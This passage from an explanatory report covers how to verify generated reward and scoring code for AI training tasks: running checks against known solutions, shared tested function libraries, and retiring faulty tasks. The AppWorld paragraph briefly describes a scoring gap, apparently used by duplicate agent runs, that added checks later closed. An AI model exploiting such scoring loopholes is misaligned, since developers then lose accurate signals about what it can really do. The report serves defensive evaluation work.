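Wherever a known solution exists, running the code is more reliable than asking a model about it. *Cowork-Gym* (2026) describes a system that tests each generated scoring program on one correct completion and on incomplete, malformed and untouched ones. Yin and colleagues found that most wrong rejections came from programs that rejected everything, so testing each rule set on one correct attempt should expose many of the worst faults. Running the code is also cheap. Rajan's comparisons on the SWE-smith data cost $45.88, about five cents per solution. In the first review, only 60 of the 169 solutions that behaved differently in a case taken from the task description were judged wrong, so someone still has to decide which differences matter.

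A reviewer from a different model family is preferable because two versions of the same model may share a misunderstanding. If the second reviewer misses exactly the defects the first missed, the last plan in the table leaves ten defective sets instead of two.

**Shared, tested components** reduce the amount of new code. The 8,887 requirements in Weng and colleagues' data fall into 11 types, such as a word count or a required opening phrase. An engineer could write and test 11 functions in a day or two, and the drafting model would only have to fill in details such as "three paragraphs". The model could still misread the prompt, but paragraphs would always be counted by the same tested code.

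A model can also build such a library. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026) had a model write and revise reward code for 20 grid-world tasks, working from recorded solutions. After about ten rounds, the model mostly stopped creating new functions and reused the ones it had. An agent trained on the resulting shared reward succeeded 92% of the time, versus 95% for one trained on the true reward.

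A fault in a shared function affects every task that uses it, but so does a repair. Abrich closed the gap in AppWorld by adding one check per template. These checks rejected all six duplicates and accepted the six correct runs, along with all 13 earlier agent runs that had passed the original tests. A developer who changes a shared function should rerun examples like these for every template that depends on it.

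**Retiring a faulty task** is the simplest remedy if there are plenty of others. In *Cowork-Gym*, the system rejects an environment after a limited number of repair attempts. Some faults are worth repairing first. An audit in *Gym-Anything* (2026) found a task that was impossible to complete because its description named the wrong response keys, and rewriting the description fixed it.

Discarding 100 suspect rule sets from 1,000 removes little training data, but it can change what the policy learns. Rules tend to fail on tasks with many valid solutions or complicated outcomes, so dropping every task whose rules fail could leave mainly tasks that are easy to score. A developer can compare the mix of tasks before and after, and keep some of the difficult ones by having a live judge score them. If half the tasks of one type have disappeared, an engineer's time is probably better spent writing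 rules for that type by hand.
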